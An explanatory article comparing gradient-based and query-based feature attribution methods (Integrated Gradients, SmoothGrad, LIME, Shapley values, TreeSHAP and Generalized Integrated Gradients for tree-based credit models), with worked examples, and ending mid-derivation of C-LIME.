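# Gradient-based explanations: why they need differentiable models, and which robust designs hold up under manipulation

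## What gradient explanations, LIME and Shapley values each need from a model

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. They produce an attribution, which is a list of scores for how much each input feature contributed to that prediction. The features might be income, debt and age for a loan model, and are usually pixels for an image classifier. Developers use the scores to find faults in their models, and lenders have a legal reason to want them. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) explains that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision.

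Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, describe Shapley values, which come from game theory, as model-agnostic, but not gradient-based methods, because these rely on properties of the model such as differentiability. A gradient method differentiates the model's output with respect to its input, so the model must have derivatives and the user must be able to access them.

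"Model-agnostic" has two meanings in this literature. Taufiq and colleagues use it to mean independent of the model's implementation. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) use it to mean that the explainer treats the model as a black box. The difference matters here because a gradient doesn't depend on the implementation, but nobody can read it directly from a black box. Below, a model-agnostic method is one that needs only the model's outputs on inputs the user chooses.

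### Attributions from derivatives

Let $f$ be the model, a function that turns an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ into one number, such as the score for one class. Many attributions also need a baseline $x'$, an input that represents the absence of the features. For images, this is often an all-black picture. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_d)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $f(x)$, relative to $x'$.

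The simplest candidate is the gradient:

$$\big[\nabla f(x)\big]_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \quad \text{for each feature } i$$

Each entry of the gradient measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) calls the result for an image a sensitivity map and requires only that the class score be piecewise differentiable. This is more useful than requiring differentiability everywhere because many image networks use the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which is not differentiable at zero.

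Sensitivity is not quite contribution. To see what drove a linear model's output, practitioners multiply each coefficient by the feature's value. The gradient is the natural stand-in for the coefficients of a nonlinear model, which suggests the score called gradient × input:

$$x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

It measures what each feature would contribute if $f$ were linear with the slopes it has at $x$. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a pixel with value 0 always scores 0, so if 0 encodes black, the map for a correctly recognised black ball on a white background never highlights the ball.

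Both scores use the slope at only one point. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and is flat afterwards. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the single feature has produced the whole change in the output, but its gradient is zero. This is usually called saturation, and it can also happen where the function is only nearly flat. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at 1.

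Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed, deals with saturation by adding up the slopes on the way from the baseline:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

It measures each feature's share of the change in output as the input travels in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$. In practice a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral. IG has a property called completeness:

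$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

The proof uses the chain rule to split the output's rate of change along the line into one term per feature. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of that rate is the total change, so the one feature in the exponential example gets the full 0.993. Sundararajan and colleagues require $f$ to be continuous everywhere, with partial derivatives that are discontinuous only on a set of measure zero. Networks of ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling operations meet these conditions. Continuity is essential because a function made of flat steps also has a derivative almost everywhere, but that derivative is zero however far the output jumps.

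SmoothGrad addresses a different trouble, which is that the gradient of a deep network can be very jagged. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image along a segment so short that a person could not tell its two ends apart. The network classified every image on the way correctly, yet the partial derivatives for a single pixel swung widely. Their remedy is to average over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

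$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

This measures average sensitivity in a neighbourhood whose size is set by $\sigma$. Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. These results were judged by eye because there was no correct map to compare with. Sarpong and Commey observe that, for well-behaved $f$, the expected value of the average equals the gradient of a blurred model whose output at $x$ is the mean of $f$ over the same noise. This equality no longer holds in versions that average the absolute values of the derivatives.

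### Attributions from queries

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, and it uses no derivatives. It starts by describing the input as a row of on/off switches that a person can understand, each standing for the presence of a word or of a patch of the image. It then creates many altered copies by turning switches off at random, queries the model on each, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a simple model $g$ to the answers:

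$$\underset{g \in G}{\arg\min} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \, \big( f(z) - g(z') \big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2 / \sigma^2}$$

$z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the binary vector marking which pieces are present in it, $D$ is a distance and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. In the LIME experiments, $\Omega$ capped the number of words or patches. When $g$ is linear, its coefficients are the attribution, and they measure how the output near $x$ responds to the presence of each piece.

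LIME assumes nothing about $f$, whose output may even be just a yes or no. A laptop needed under three seconds to explain a prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees using 5,000 samples, while a prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes. But LIME fits a linear model, so where $f$ bends sharply even close to $x$, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

The Shapley value comes from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game. The features are the players, and a value function $v(S)$ gives the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. With $N$ the set of all $d$ features, feature $i$ receives

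$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features are put in random order, so $\phi_i$ is the average change in $v$ when $i$ is added. Researchers disagree about how to define $v$. The simplest choice, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, is to keep the features in $S$ as they are in $x$, set the others to their values in $x'$, and run the model. The scores then add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. This completeness holds for any function, because the successive changes in every ordering add up to that difference.

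### One function worked through

Sundararajan and Najmi compare integrated gradients (IG) with baseline Shapley using the function $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 + x_2)^3$, with input $(5, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. The output is 216 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

Both partial derivatives are $3(x_1 + x_2)^2$, so the gradient at the input is $(108, 108)$. This correctly describes sensitivity, because the function depends only on the sum, so a small increase in either feature has the same effect. In expectation, SmoothGrad raises both entries to $108 + 6\sigma^2$. Gradient × input gives 540 and 108, which add up to 648, three times the change they are meant to account for.

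For IG, the point on the line at fraction $\alpha$ is $(5\alpha, \alpha)$, where each partial derivative is $3(6\alpha)^2 = 108\alpha^2$. The integral from 0 to 1 is 36. Multiplying this by the change in each feature along the line, 5 and 1, gives attributions of 180 and 36.

Baseline Shapley needs four model outputs and no derivatives: $f(0,0) = 0$, $f(5,0) = 125$, $f(0,1) = 1$ and $f(5,1) = 216$. Adding $x_1$ first raises the output by 125, and adding it second raises the output by 215, for an average of 170. For $x_2$, the increases are 1 and 91, for an average of 46.

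IG and baseline Shapley both distribute exactly 216, but they divide it differently. IG splits the total 5 to 1, in proportion to the feature values. Baseline Shapley gives the small feature a larger share, because in half of the orderings it is added after the large one, when the curve is already steep. Sundararajan and Najmi find the IG answer "a bit more principled" in this case, though not decisively. They also note that IG runs the model only on points along the line from the baseline to the input, which for an image and a black baseline are dimmer versions of the same picture, while baseline Shapley runs it on mixtures of real and black pixels, which are less realistic.

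### Access and kind of function

A method can make two separate demands: on the user's access to the model, and on the kind of function the model computes.

| Method | Access | Kind of function |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient × input | Derivatives at the input | Differentiable at the input, and not flat there |
| Integrated Gradients | Derivatives along the line from the baseline | Continuous, differentiable almost everywhere |
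| SmoothGrad | Derivatives at noisy copies of the input | Continuous, differentiable almost everywhere |
| LIME | Queries | Any |
| Shapley value | Queries | Any |

Comparisons often treat differentiability and access to a model's internals as one requirement. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) has a single "Model Agnostic" column, with a tick for LIME and for SHAP (the best-known method based on Shapley values) and a cross for SmoothGrad, which Galinkin says works only with differentiable models. But a model can meet one requirement without the other. A neural network behind a commercial interface computes a differentiable function, but its users can only send queries, and estimating derivatives takes extra queries. An ensemble of decision trees on the user's own disk can be inspected in full but has no informative gradient.

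Requiring a differentiable function also does not tie gradient methods to one architecture. Sundararajan and colleagues call an attribution method implementation-invariant if it gives identical scores to any two networks whose outputs agree on every input. Gradients have this property because a derivative depends only on the function, not on how the network computes it. The chain rule, which software uses to compute a gradient layer by layer, yields the same answer whatever the intermediate steps. IG and SmoothGrad inherit the property, and all three methods work on a convolutional network, a transformer or a logistic regression.

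Methods that pass something other than true derivatives through the layers can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and Najmi show this for Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley value one layer at a time. For the function $x_1 x_2 x_3$, with all inputs at 1 and all baselines at 0, the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network computes $(x_1 x_2) x_3$, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$. Baseline Shapley on the whole function gives each input 1/3, as does IG.

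Gradient methods are strictly invariant to how a function is coded only where its derivatives exist, so kinks are a small exception. For example, the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no derivative anywhere on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. It can be coded as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ or as $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If the software takes the ReLU's slope at zero to be zero, IG gives all the credit to $x_2$ under the first coding and all of it to $x_1$ under the second.

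Shapley values are model-agnostic by definition, because the formula uses only the model's outputs. Exact computation needs outputs for all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features, and Sarpong and Commey put its practical limit at about 20 features. Some shortcuts only query the model, such as sampling random feature orderings or using KernelSHAP, a LIME-style regression with special weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. Others are faster because they read the model's internals, and TreeSHAP is the standard one for decision trees.

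The popular path-dependent variant of TreeSHAP handles an absent feature by following both branches of any split on it and weighting each branch by the share of training cases that took it. Its scores therefore depend on how the tree arranges its splits. Suppose the output is 1 when two yes/no features are both on and 0 otherwise, and that in the training data both are on in 40 percent of cases, both are off in 40 percent, and each is on alone in 10 percent. Two trees compute this function, one testing $x_1$ first and the other testing $x_2$ first. For an input with both features on, the tree that tests $x_1$ first gives a value of 0.8 when only $x_1$ is known, because $x_2$ is on in 80 percent of the training cases that reach the second split. It gives 0.5 when only $x_2$ is known, because the first split divides the training cases evenly. The scores are then 0.45 for $x_1$ and 0.15 for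 $x_2$, and the other tree gives the reverse. Shapley values that fill in the absent feature from the training data as a whole, regardless of the tree, are 0.3 for each feature.

Filom and colleagues give an example of two trees with identical outputs and nearly identical fit statistics for which path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks different features first over a non-negligible part of the data. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, prove the general point and add that when features are correlated, the scores may not approach the model's true Shapley values even with unlimited data. Sarpong and Commey, in their survey, describe TreeSHAP as implementation invariant without distinguishing its variants, but this is true only of the slower, interventional variant, which averages the model's outputs over a background sample.

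### Manipulation, stability and faithfulness

Realistic inputs occupy a small part of the input space, called the data manifold. For images, most arrangements of pixels don't depict anything, and those that do lie in a region with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. For calculations, Taufiq and colleagues define the manifold through the density $p$ of the data, as the set of points where $p(x) > \varepsilon$ for some small threshold $\varepsilon$. Accuracy tests use inputs from this region, so they normally don't check how a model behaves elsewhere.

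Someone can make an explanation misleading by manipulating either the input or the model. In an input manipulation, anyone who supplies inputs can add a small change $\delta$ so that $f(x + \delta)$ stays close to $f(x)$ but the attribution changes a lot. A model manipulation replaces $f$ with another model that gives nearly the same predictions on the data manifold but very different attributions. Whoever builds or owns the model can do this, including a company that wants to hide a bias. Implementation invariance does not prevent model manipulation, because the two models compute different functions even though their predictions nearly match on the data people test.

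Resistance to input manipulation is a form of stability. A standard measure is the largest change in the attribution $\phi$ within a radius $r$ of the input:

$$\sup_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|$$

Stability differs from faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. An attribution that returned the same scores for every input would be perfectly stable and worthless. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient for image networks, comes close to this. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments by Adebayo and colleagues in which its maps looked much the same after random weights replaced the trained ones. The raw gradient has the opposite problem, because it is exact at one point but may be quite different at the next. Smilkov and colleagues concede that the speckle in a raw sensitivity map might accurately show scattered pixels on which the network relies.

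Researchers can also score faithfulness by using the attribution to predict how the output will respond to random changes in the input, then measuring the squared error. According to Sarpong and Commey, Yeh and colleagues proved that smoothing an attribution makes it more stable and, under certain conditions, no less faithful by this measure. Stability and faithfulness can therefore improve together when faithfulness means accuracy over a neighbourhood of the input, but a smoothed attribution may still be wrong about the slope at the input itself.

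## A credit score built on decision trees, where the gradient is zero

US lenders must give reasons to the applicants they decline, but the tree-based models common in finance have no informative gradient to base those reasons on. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to derive reasons from such models. All five authors worked at ZestFinance, a company that sold lending models. The paper's simplest case is a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. A lender can also combine the trees with a neural network, either by taking a weighted sum of the two outputs or by feeding both into another network.

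A rank transformation then replaces the raw score with the share of applicants who score lower. Lenders typically want to approve a fixed percentage of applications, so an applicant's rank matters more to them than the raw score. Merrill and colleagues approximate the transformation with connected line segments. The transformation stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, so it can change each feature's share of the final result.

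### Where the gradient disappears

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold and returns the fixed value stored at the leaf it reaches. A small change in the input doesn't change the output unless it crosses a threshold, where the output jumps. The derivative is therefore zero between thresholds and doesn't exist at the jumps. Adding more trees creates more jumps, and ranking the result changes their size, but the derivative between them is still zero.

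Consider a tree with two splits:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_1 > 0.3 \text{ and } x_2 > 0.6 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x_1$ could be income and $x_2$ the length of a credit history, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline is a declined applicant at $(0,0)$ and the input is an approved one at $(1,1)$. The gradient at the input is $(0,0)$, and SmoothGrad just averages zeros. IG integrates along the straight line from the baseline to the input, where both partial derivatives are zero except at the point where $x_2$ reaches 0.6, and a single point adds nothing to an integral. IG therefore gives each feature 0, although the output changed by 1.

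The failure can be harder to notice in a mixed model than in a pure tree model, where every attribution is zero. Suppose the raw score is $x_1 + s$, where $x_1$ stands for the smooth output of a neural network and $s$ is a tree that returns 1 if $x_2 > 0.5$ and 0 otherwise. Let $(x_1 + s)^2 / 4$ stand in for the rank transformation, so the final score rises from 0 at $(0,0)$ to 1 at $(1,1)$. IG gives 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. These look like ordinary attributions for a model that ignores $x_2$, and a reader would have to add them up to notice that they account for only half of the change in the final score.

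### Why continuity matters

Sundararajan and colleagues require a model to be continuous and to have derivatives almost everywhere for completeness to hold. Tree ensembles meet only the second condition, because their thresholds take up no volume but their output jumps. IG adds up rates of change, so it misses these jumps, which have no rate of change.

Even continuity isn't quite enough. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, give Cantor's staircase as a counterexample. This function equals 1/2 on the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, 1/4 and 3/4 on the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on without end. The flat pieces have a total length of 1, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and IG would again give a total of zero, even though the function climbs continuously from 0 to 1.

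Lerma and Lucas close the gap by requiring the model to be Lipschitz continuous, which puts a ceiling $K$ on its steepness:

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le K \, \|x - y\| \quad \text{for all } x, y$$

If a model's steepness has an upper limit, the integral of its derivative along a line equals the total change in its output, provided that the model has derivatives at almost every point of that line. A ReLU network has such a limit because each layer takes weighted sums, which have a fixed maximum steepness, and then applies a function whose slope is 0 or 1. Trees and Cantor's staircase have no limit on their steepness. The requirement about the line is needed for cases like $\max(x_1, x_2)$ on the diagonal, where the path runs along a kink instead of across it.

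Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, state a simpler condition that is enough in practice: the model must be continuous and piecewise differentiable. ReLU networks and splines meet it. Many recent networks have no kinks at all, because smooth activation functions are now the norm, according to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026). The same paper describes the older image network ResNet101 as piecewise linear, with a gradient that is constant on each piece and changes in steps between them. A tree does not meet the condition because its output itself changes in steps.

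Kinks don't break completeness, but they can make the scores unstable. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) proves that if a model contains ReLU or max operations, its IG scores may not be Lipschitz continuous in the input. For example, for the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$, IG attributes the whole output to $x_1$ at the input $(1, 0.99)$ and to $x_2$ at $(0.99, 1)$.

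### Integrated gradients with jumps

Merrill and colleagues extended IG to models whose jumps all occur where a single feature crosses a threshold. These include trees, neural networks and continuous combinations of the two. Their method, Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG), keeps IG's baseline and straight-line path.

GIG starts by collecting every threshold in the trees and finding where the line meets it. If feature $i$ goes from $x'_i$ to $x_i$, the line meets a threshold $t$ on that feature at

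$$\alpha = \frac{t - x'_i}{x_i - x'_i}$$

Between these crossings, every tree's output is constant, so the model is continuous and GIG integrates its gradient exactly as IG does. In a model made only of trees, that gradient is zero, so all the credit comes from the crossings.

GIG handles a crossing by treating the jump as the limit of ever steeper ramps. Suppose the output jumps by $J$ when $x_2$ passes a threshold. A ramp of width $h$ has a slope of $J/h$ in $x_2$ and no slope in any other feature. Integrating across it gives $J$ however small $h$ becomes, so in the limit $x_2$ receives the whole jump. This result depends on the choice of ramps. Some continuous functions converge to the same step but also rise with $x_1$ near the crossing, and these would divide $J$ between the two features. Merrill and colleagues concede that the limit is "ill-defined in general", and they use only ramps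 that are level along the threshold.

Sometimes the line crosses thresholds on several features at the same point, called a corner. If $k$ thresholds meet there, they divide the space around the corner into $2^k$ cells. GIG sets $v(S)$ to the output in the cell just past the thresholds in $S$ and just short of the others, then splits the jump among the features with the Shapley formula. Merrill and colleagues found that typically no more than a few crossings in a thousand were corners. Extra terms handle a baseline or an input that lies exactly on a threshold.

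In the mixed example, the line crosses the threshold on $x_2$ halfway along, where the final score jumps from 0.0625 to 0.5625. GIG assigns that 0.5 jump to $x_2$ and keeps the 0.5 that IG assigned to $x_1$, so the two attributions add up to the full change in score. Before GIG, Merrill and colleagues could explain a weighted sum of trees and a network by applying Shapley values to the trees and IG to the network, then adding the attributions with the same weights. This doesn't work if the sum is then squared or ranked, because the tree's effect on the final score depends on the network's output.

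*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, the usual gradient-free alternative, as a fast and exact way to compute Shapley values for trees. Merrill and colleagues accept it for raw tree scores, but they object that its explanations carry over to ranks only if the features are statistically independent, which they almost never are in lending. Computing Shapley values directly from the ranked output, by querying the whole system, avoids this problem but takes far more computation when a model has hundreds of features.

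### Two answers for one tree

For the two-split tree, the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ crosses the threshold on $x_1$ at $\alpha = 0.3$, but the output stays at 0 because $x_2$ is still too low. At $\alpha = 0.6$, $x_2$ crosses its threshold and the output jumps to 1, so GIG gives all the credit to $x_2$. Baseline Shapley uses the outputs at the four corners of the square, which are $f(0,0) = f(1,0) = f(0,1) = 0$ and $f(1,1) = 1$. Whichever feature changes first, the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second changes, so each feature receives half the credit.

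The credit GIG assigns to each feature depends on which threshold the line reaches last. In the table, the threshold on $x_2$ stays at 0.6 while the threshold on $x_1$ varies. Each cell lists the credit for $x_1$, then for $x_2$.

| Threshold on $x_1$ | IG | GIG | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 0.6 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 0.7 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |

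A nonlinear change of scale can have the same effect. If an analyst records the cube root of $x_1$ instead of $x_1$, the baseline and the input stay at 0 and 1, but the threshold of 0.3 becomes about 0.67. The tree makes the same decision about every applicant, yet GIG now gives all the credit to $x_1$. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) acknowledge in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* that re-expressing a feature on a nonlinear scale bends the path and changes path-based scores but does not change Shapley values.

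For the declined applicant at $(0,0)$, the even split is more useful, because someone who learned only about $x_2$ and raised it to 1 would still be declined. The case for GIG is that baseline Shapley relies on the model's outputs at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. When the two features are strongly correlated, there may be no real applicants at those points, and the outputs there could be close to arbitrary. Sundararajan and colleagues found the same disagreement for the continuous function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, moving from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$. IG gives the whole change to $x_1$, while the Shapley method gives each feature one half, and they called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". For neural networks, van Liere and van Leeuwen have since put IG and baseline Shapley into one family with an adjustable step size. A step of one feature gives baseline Shapley, and a step equal to the number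 of features gives IG.

This bears on the claim of Merrill and colleagues that GIG is "the only correct method" under a small set of reasonable axioms. Baseline Shapley meets most of those axioms too. Its scores add up to the change in output, it gives zero to a feature that doesn't affect the model or doesn't change, and reversing the direction of the comparison reverses the signs. But it fails an axiom called insensitivity to remote change, which requires the scores to depend only on the model's behaviour close to the path. Baseline Shapley depends on $f(1,0)$ and $f(0,1)$, which are far from the diagonal. So GIG is the right method for anyone who has already decided that only the straight line counts. A lender who cared more about keeping scores the same under a nonlinear change of scale would have grounds to reject it.

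The symmetry axiom as printed is also too strong. It requires equal scores for any two features that the model treats interchangeably, even when their values differ. The function $x_1 + x_2$ treats its features interchangeably, but from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$ IG gives them 1 and 3, so the axiom rules out IG, the method that GIG extends. Sundararajan and colleagues avoid this by applying symmetry only when the two features have equal values at the input and equal values at the baseline. Merrill and colleagues use their stronger wording to prove that corners must be split equally, so that proof also needs repair. They also cite Sundararajan and colleagues for the claim that the straight line is the only path that satisfies symmetry, but Lerma and Lucas later built a family of curved paths that satisfies the same definition of symmetry.

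A year after working on the GIG paper, Ward, Kamkar and Budzik were more modest about it. They wrote that uniqueness claims in this field generally depend on slight variations in the axioms and are irrelevant for most applications. They recommend Shapley values where switching a feature directly from one value to another is meaningful, and a straight-line path where gradual change is meaningful.

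### How GIG performed

The 2019 experiments used no loan data. In the first, Merrill and colleagues took a standard artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, added a third feature, and trained boosted trees on three versions of the data. GIG gave the added feature essentially no credit when it was pure noise, some credit when it was half noise and half the correct answer, and all the credit when it was the correct answer. This is a useful check that the method works, but an easy one that any reasonable attribution method should pass.

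Merrill and colleagues compared GIG with TreeSHAP on points from two overlapping ovals. GIG's scores clustered more tightly around three values, one for each oval and one for the overlap, and they took this to reflect the data better. But they had no correct attributions to check the scores against, and scores that separate the classes neatly may not best describe how the model computes its output.

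The last experiment used real data on forest cover, with a forest of 100 randomised trees, a neural network, and several combinations of the two. Ranking the network's output left its top four features in place but moved vertical distance to water from ninth to fifth. This supports the argument that lenders should explain the score they actually use. The experiment also shows that GIG can run on mixed systems, but not that its scores for them are right. The paper cites two patent applications by its authors on decomposing such models, so they had a commercial interest in both the method and the problem.

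To test stability, Ward and colleagues later trained a forest on 600 points clustered along a diagonal, so that the two features were strongly correlated, and explained 20 points on that diagonal. GIG and Shapley values both gave the features roughly equal credit. They then retrained the forest with 25, 100 and 200 extra points scattered across the whole square. With 200, the Shapley values made the first feature up to six times as important as the second, while the GIG scores stayed fairly steady. Ward and colleagues count this in favour of GIG's straight-line path, because it stays closer to the data. However, the extra points had made the forest more accurate away from the diagonal, so the Shapley values reflected a real change in the model. Whether an explanation should ignore that change depends on whether anyone will use the model away from the diagonal.

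Feng, Zhou and colleagues, model risk specialists at the bank Wells Fargo writing in their own names, criticize GIG in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022). They say it "just uses BShap" (baseline Shapley) at the jumps and is therefore not particularly novel. GIG does use baseline Shapley at each jump, but the two methods' overall scores can still differ as much as they do for the two-split tree. They recommend using baseline Shapley throughout because it works for both trees and networks. In their simulations with ReLU networks, the differences between baseline Shapley and IG were not excessively large, so a bank that switched from IG would usually see similar explanations.

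### Words and categories

A gradient can also be missing because of the input. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an identification number. These numbers are only labels, so going from token 500 to token 501 is not a small change in the text. A derivative with respect to the number therefore has no meaning, even if the rest of the network is smooth.

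The standard solution is to differentiate one step later. The network looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a list of numbers that it learned during training. Everything after the lookup is continuous. If $e$ is the embedding of one word, $e'$ is its baseline and $g$ is the rest of the model with the other words as further inputs, then the word's IG score is the sum over the embedding's coordinates:

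$$\sum_{j} (e_j - e'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g\big(e' + \alpha (e - e')\big)}{\partial e_j} \, d\alpha$$

The full calculation moves all the words from their baselines together, and their scores add up to the total change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. This is mathematically valid, but the points between the zero vector and a word's embedding generally don't correspond to any word, so the gradients there measure how the model responds to inputs that no text can produce. Methods that delete or replace whole words avoid those points, although a sentence with missing words may also be unusual.

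Categories in a lending model, such as renting or owning a home, raise the same difficulty. Analysts often give each category its own column of zeros and ones. If a tree splits such a column at 0.5, its output jumps halfway along the line between the baseline and the applicant. Every other yes/no feature that differs between the two causes a jump at the same point, so the jumps all meet in a single corner, where GIG applies the Shapley formula to all of these features at once. This explains Ward and colleagues' claim that GIG reproduces the Shapley values for trees with purely discrete inputs. It also means that the computation again grows exponentially. Ten such features produce 1,024 cells, which they suggest sampling. Some of those cells describe impossible applicants, such as one who both rents and owns the same home.

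### What the software documentation requires

Current tools mostly limit gradient-based methods to differentiable models. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*, the guide to its explanation service, warns that IG "does not work for non-differentiable models". It classes an ensemble of trees and neural networks, as in the lending case, as non-differentiable and recommends Shapley values estimated from sampled feature orderings. Google Cloud also requires users who choose IG to supply an encoded version of any input that is not differentiable, such as the output of a lookup table. Google Cloud stopped adding features to the explanation service on 16 March 2026, will shut it down on 16 March 2027, and points users to the open-source SHAP and LIME libraries.

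The *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* for Captum, a library developed by Facebook, says that IG and the plain gradient apply to "any model that can be represented as a differentiable function". Captum's methods based on removing features, including Shapley values, work with any traditional or neural network model. "Differentiable" here loosely includes ReLU networks, since Captum recommends one of its gradient methods specifically for them. For language models, Captum's *API Reference* lists one class for gradient attributions and another for general ones.

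Query methods work on a wider range of models, but they need more computation. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, one feature ordering takes 10,000 calls to the network, while IG needs a few hundred at most. Google's guide says that sampled Shapley works on differentiable models but uses more computation than necessary.

The *Algorithm overview* in the documentation of another library, Alibi, separates access to the model from differentiability. It marks some methods as needing only a prediction function, others as needing the model's internals, and a third group as treating the model as a black box but still assuming that it is differentiable.

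## Estimating gradients from queries alone

A user who can only query a model can still estimate its slopes. In the simplest method, finite differences, the user queries the model at $x$, raises one feature by a small amount $h$, queries again, and divides the change in output by $h$. Doing this for every feature takes one query per feature plus one for the starting point, or 268,204 queries for a color image of 299 by 299 pixels. The method also fails on a decision tree, because a small step rarely crosses a threshold, so the difference is usually zero. A gradient-like explanation that works for any model therefore has to use larger steps, and for images it also has to use far fewer queries than there are features.

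### A smooth stand-in for the classifier

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010) defined the explanation of a prediction as the local gradient of a class probability. They wrote that decision trees were then the only classifiers that explained individual predictions, and they wanted a method that would do so for any classifier.

Some of those other models have no usable gradient either. A nearest-neighbor classifier labels a point by a vote among the closest training examples, so its output is constant except where it jumps. A support vector machine with the common Gaussian kernel has a smooth decision function, but that function approaches zero away from the data, and its slope can have the wrong sign beyond the outermost points.

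Baehrens and colleagues replaced such a classifier $g$ with a smooth imitation called a Parzen window classifier:

$$\hat p(c \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, g(x_i) = c} k(x - x_i)}{\sum_i k(x - x_i)}, \qquad k(z) = e^{-\|z\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

The $x_i$ are training points, and $g(x_i)$ is the label the original classifier gives each one. The estimated probability of class $c$ is the share of nearby points that $g$ puts in that class, with closer points counting more. This function has a gradient everywhere, and computing the gradient requires only labels from $g$. Baehrens and colleagues chose the width $\sigma$ at which the imitation disagreed with $g$ least often.

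Baehrens and colleagues fitted a smooth imitation to a nearest-neighbor classifier that separated one species of iris from two others. The explanations showed that one of the other species had smaller petals than the first and one had larger petals, which a single ranking of features for the whole dataset would miss. For a support vector machine that told handwritten 2s from 8s, the imitation gave a different label from the original on 2 of 100 test images. But matching labels are weak evidence that the slopes match, since many smooth functions cross one half at the same place with different steepness. Baehrens and colleagues also warn that the imitation must be fitted carefully when there are many features.

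### Why C-LIME and SmoothGrad agree

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) studied a purely local alternative, C-LIME, in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. This version of LIME for continuous features adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$ to the input many times, queries the model on each noisy copy, and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. It omits LIME's on/off switches and complexity penalty. It also omits the distance weights, because Gaussian noise already puts more copies close to the input.

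With unlimited samples, C-LIME chooses the intercept $b$ and weights $w$ that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[ \big( f(x + \varepsilon) - b - w^\top \varepsilon \big)^2 \big]$$

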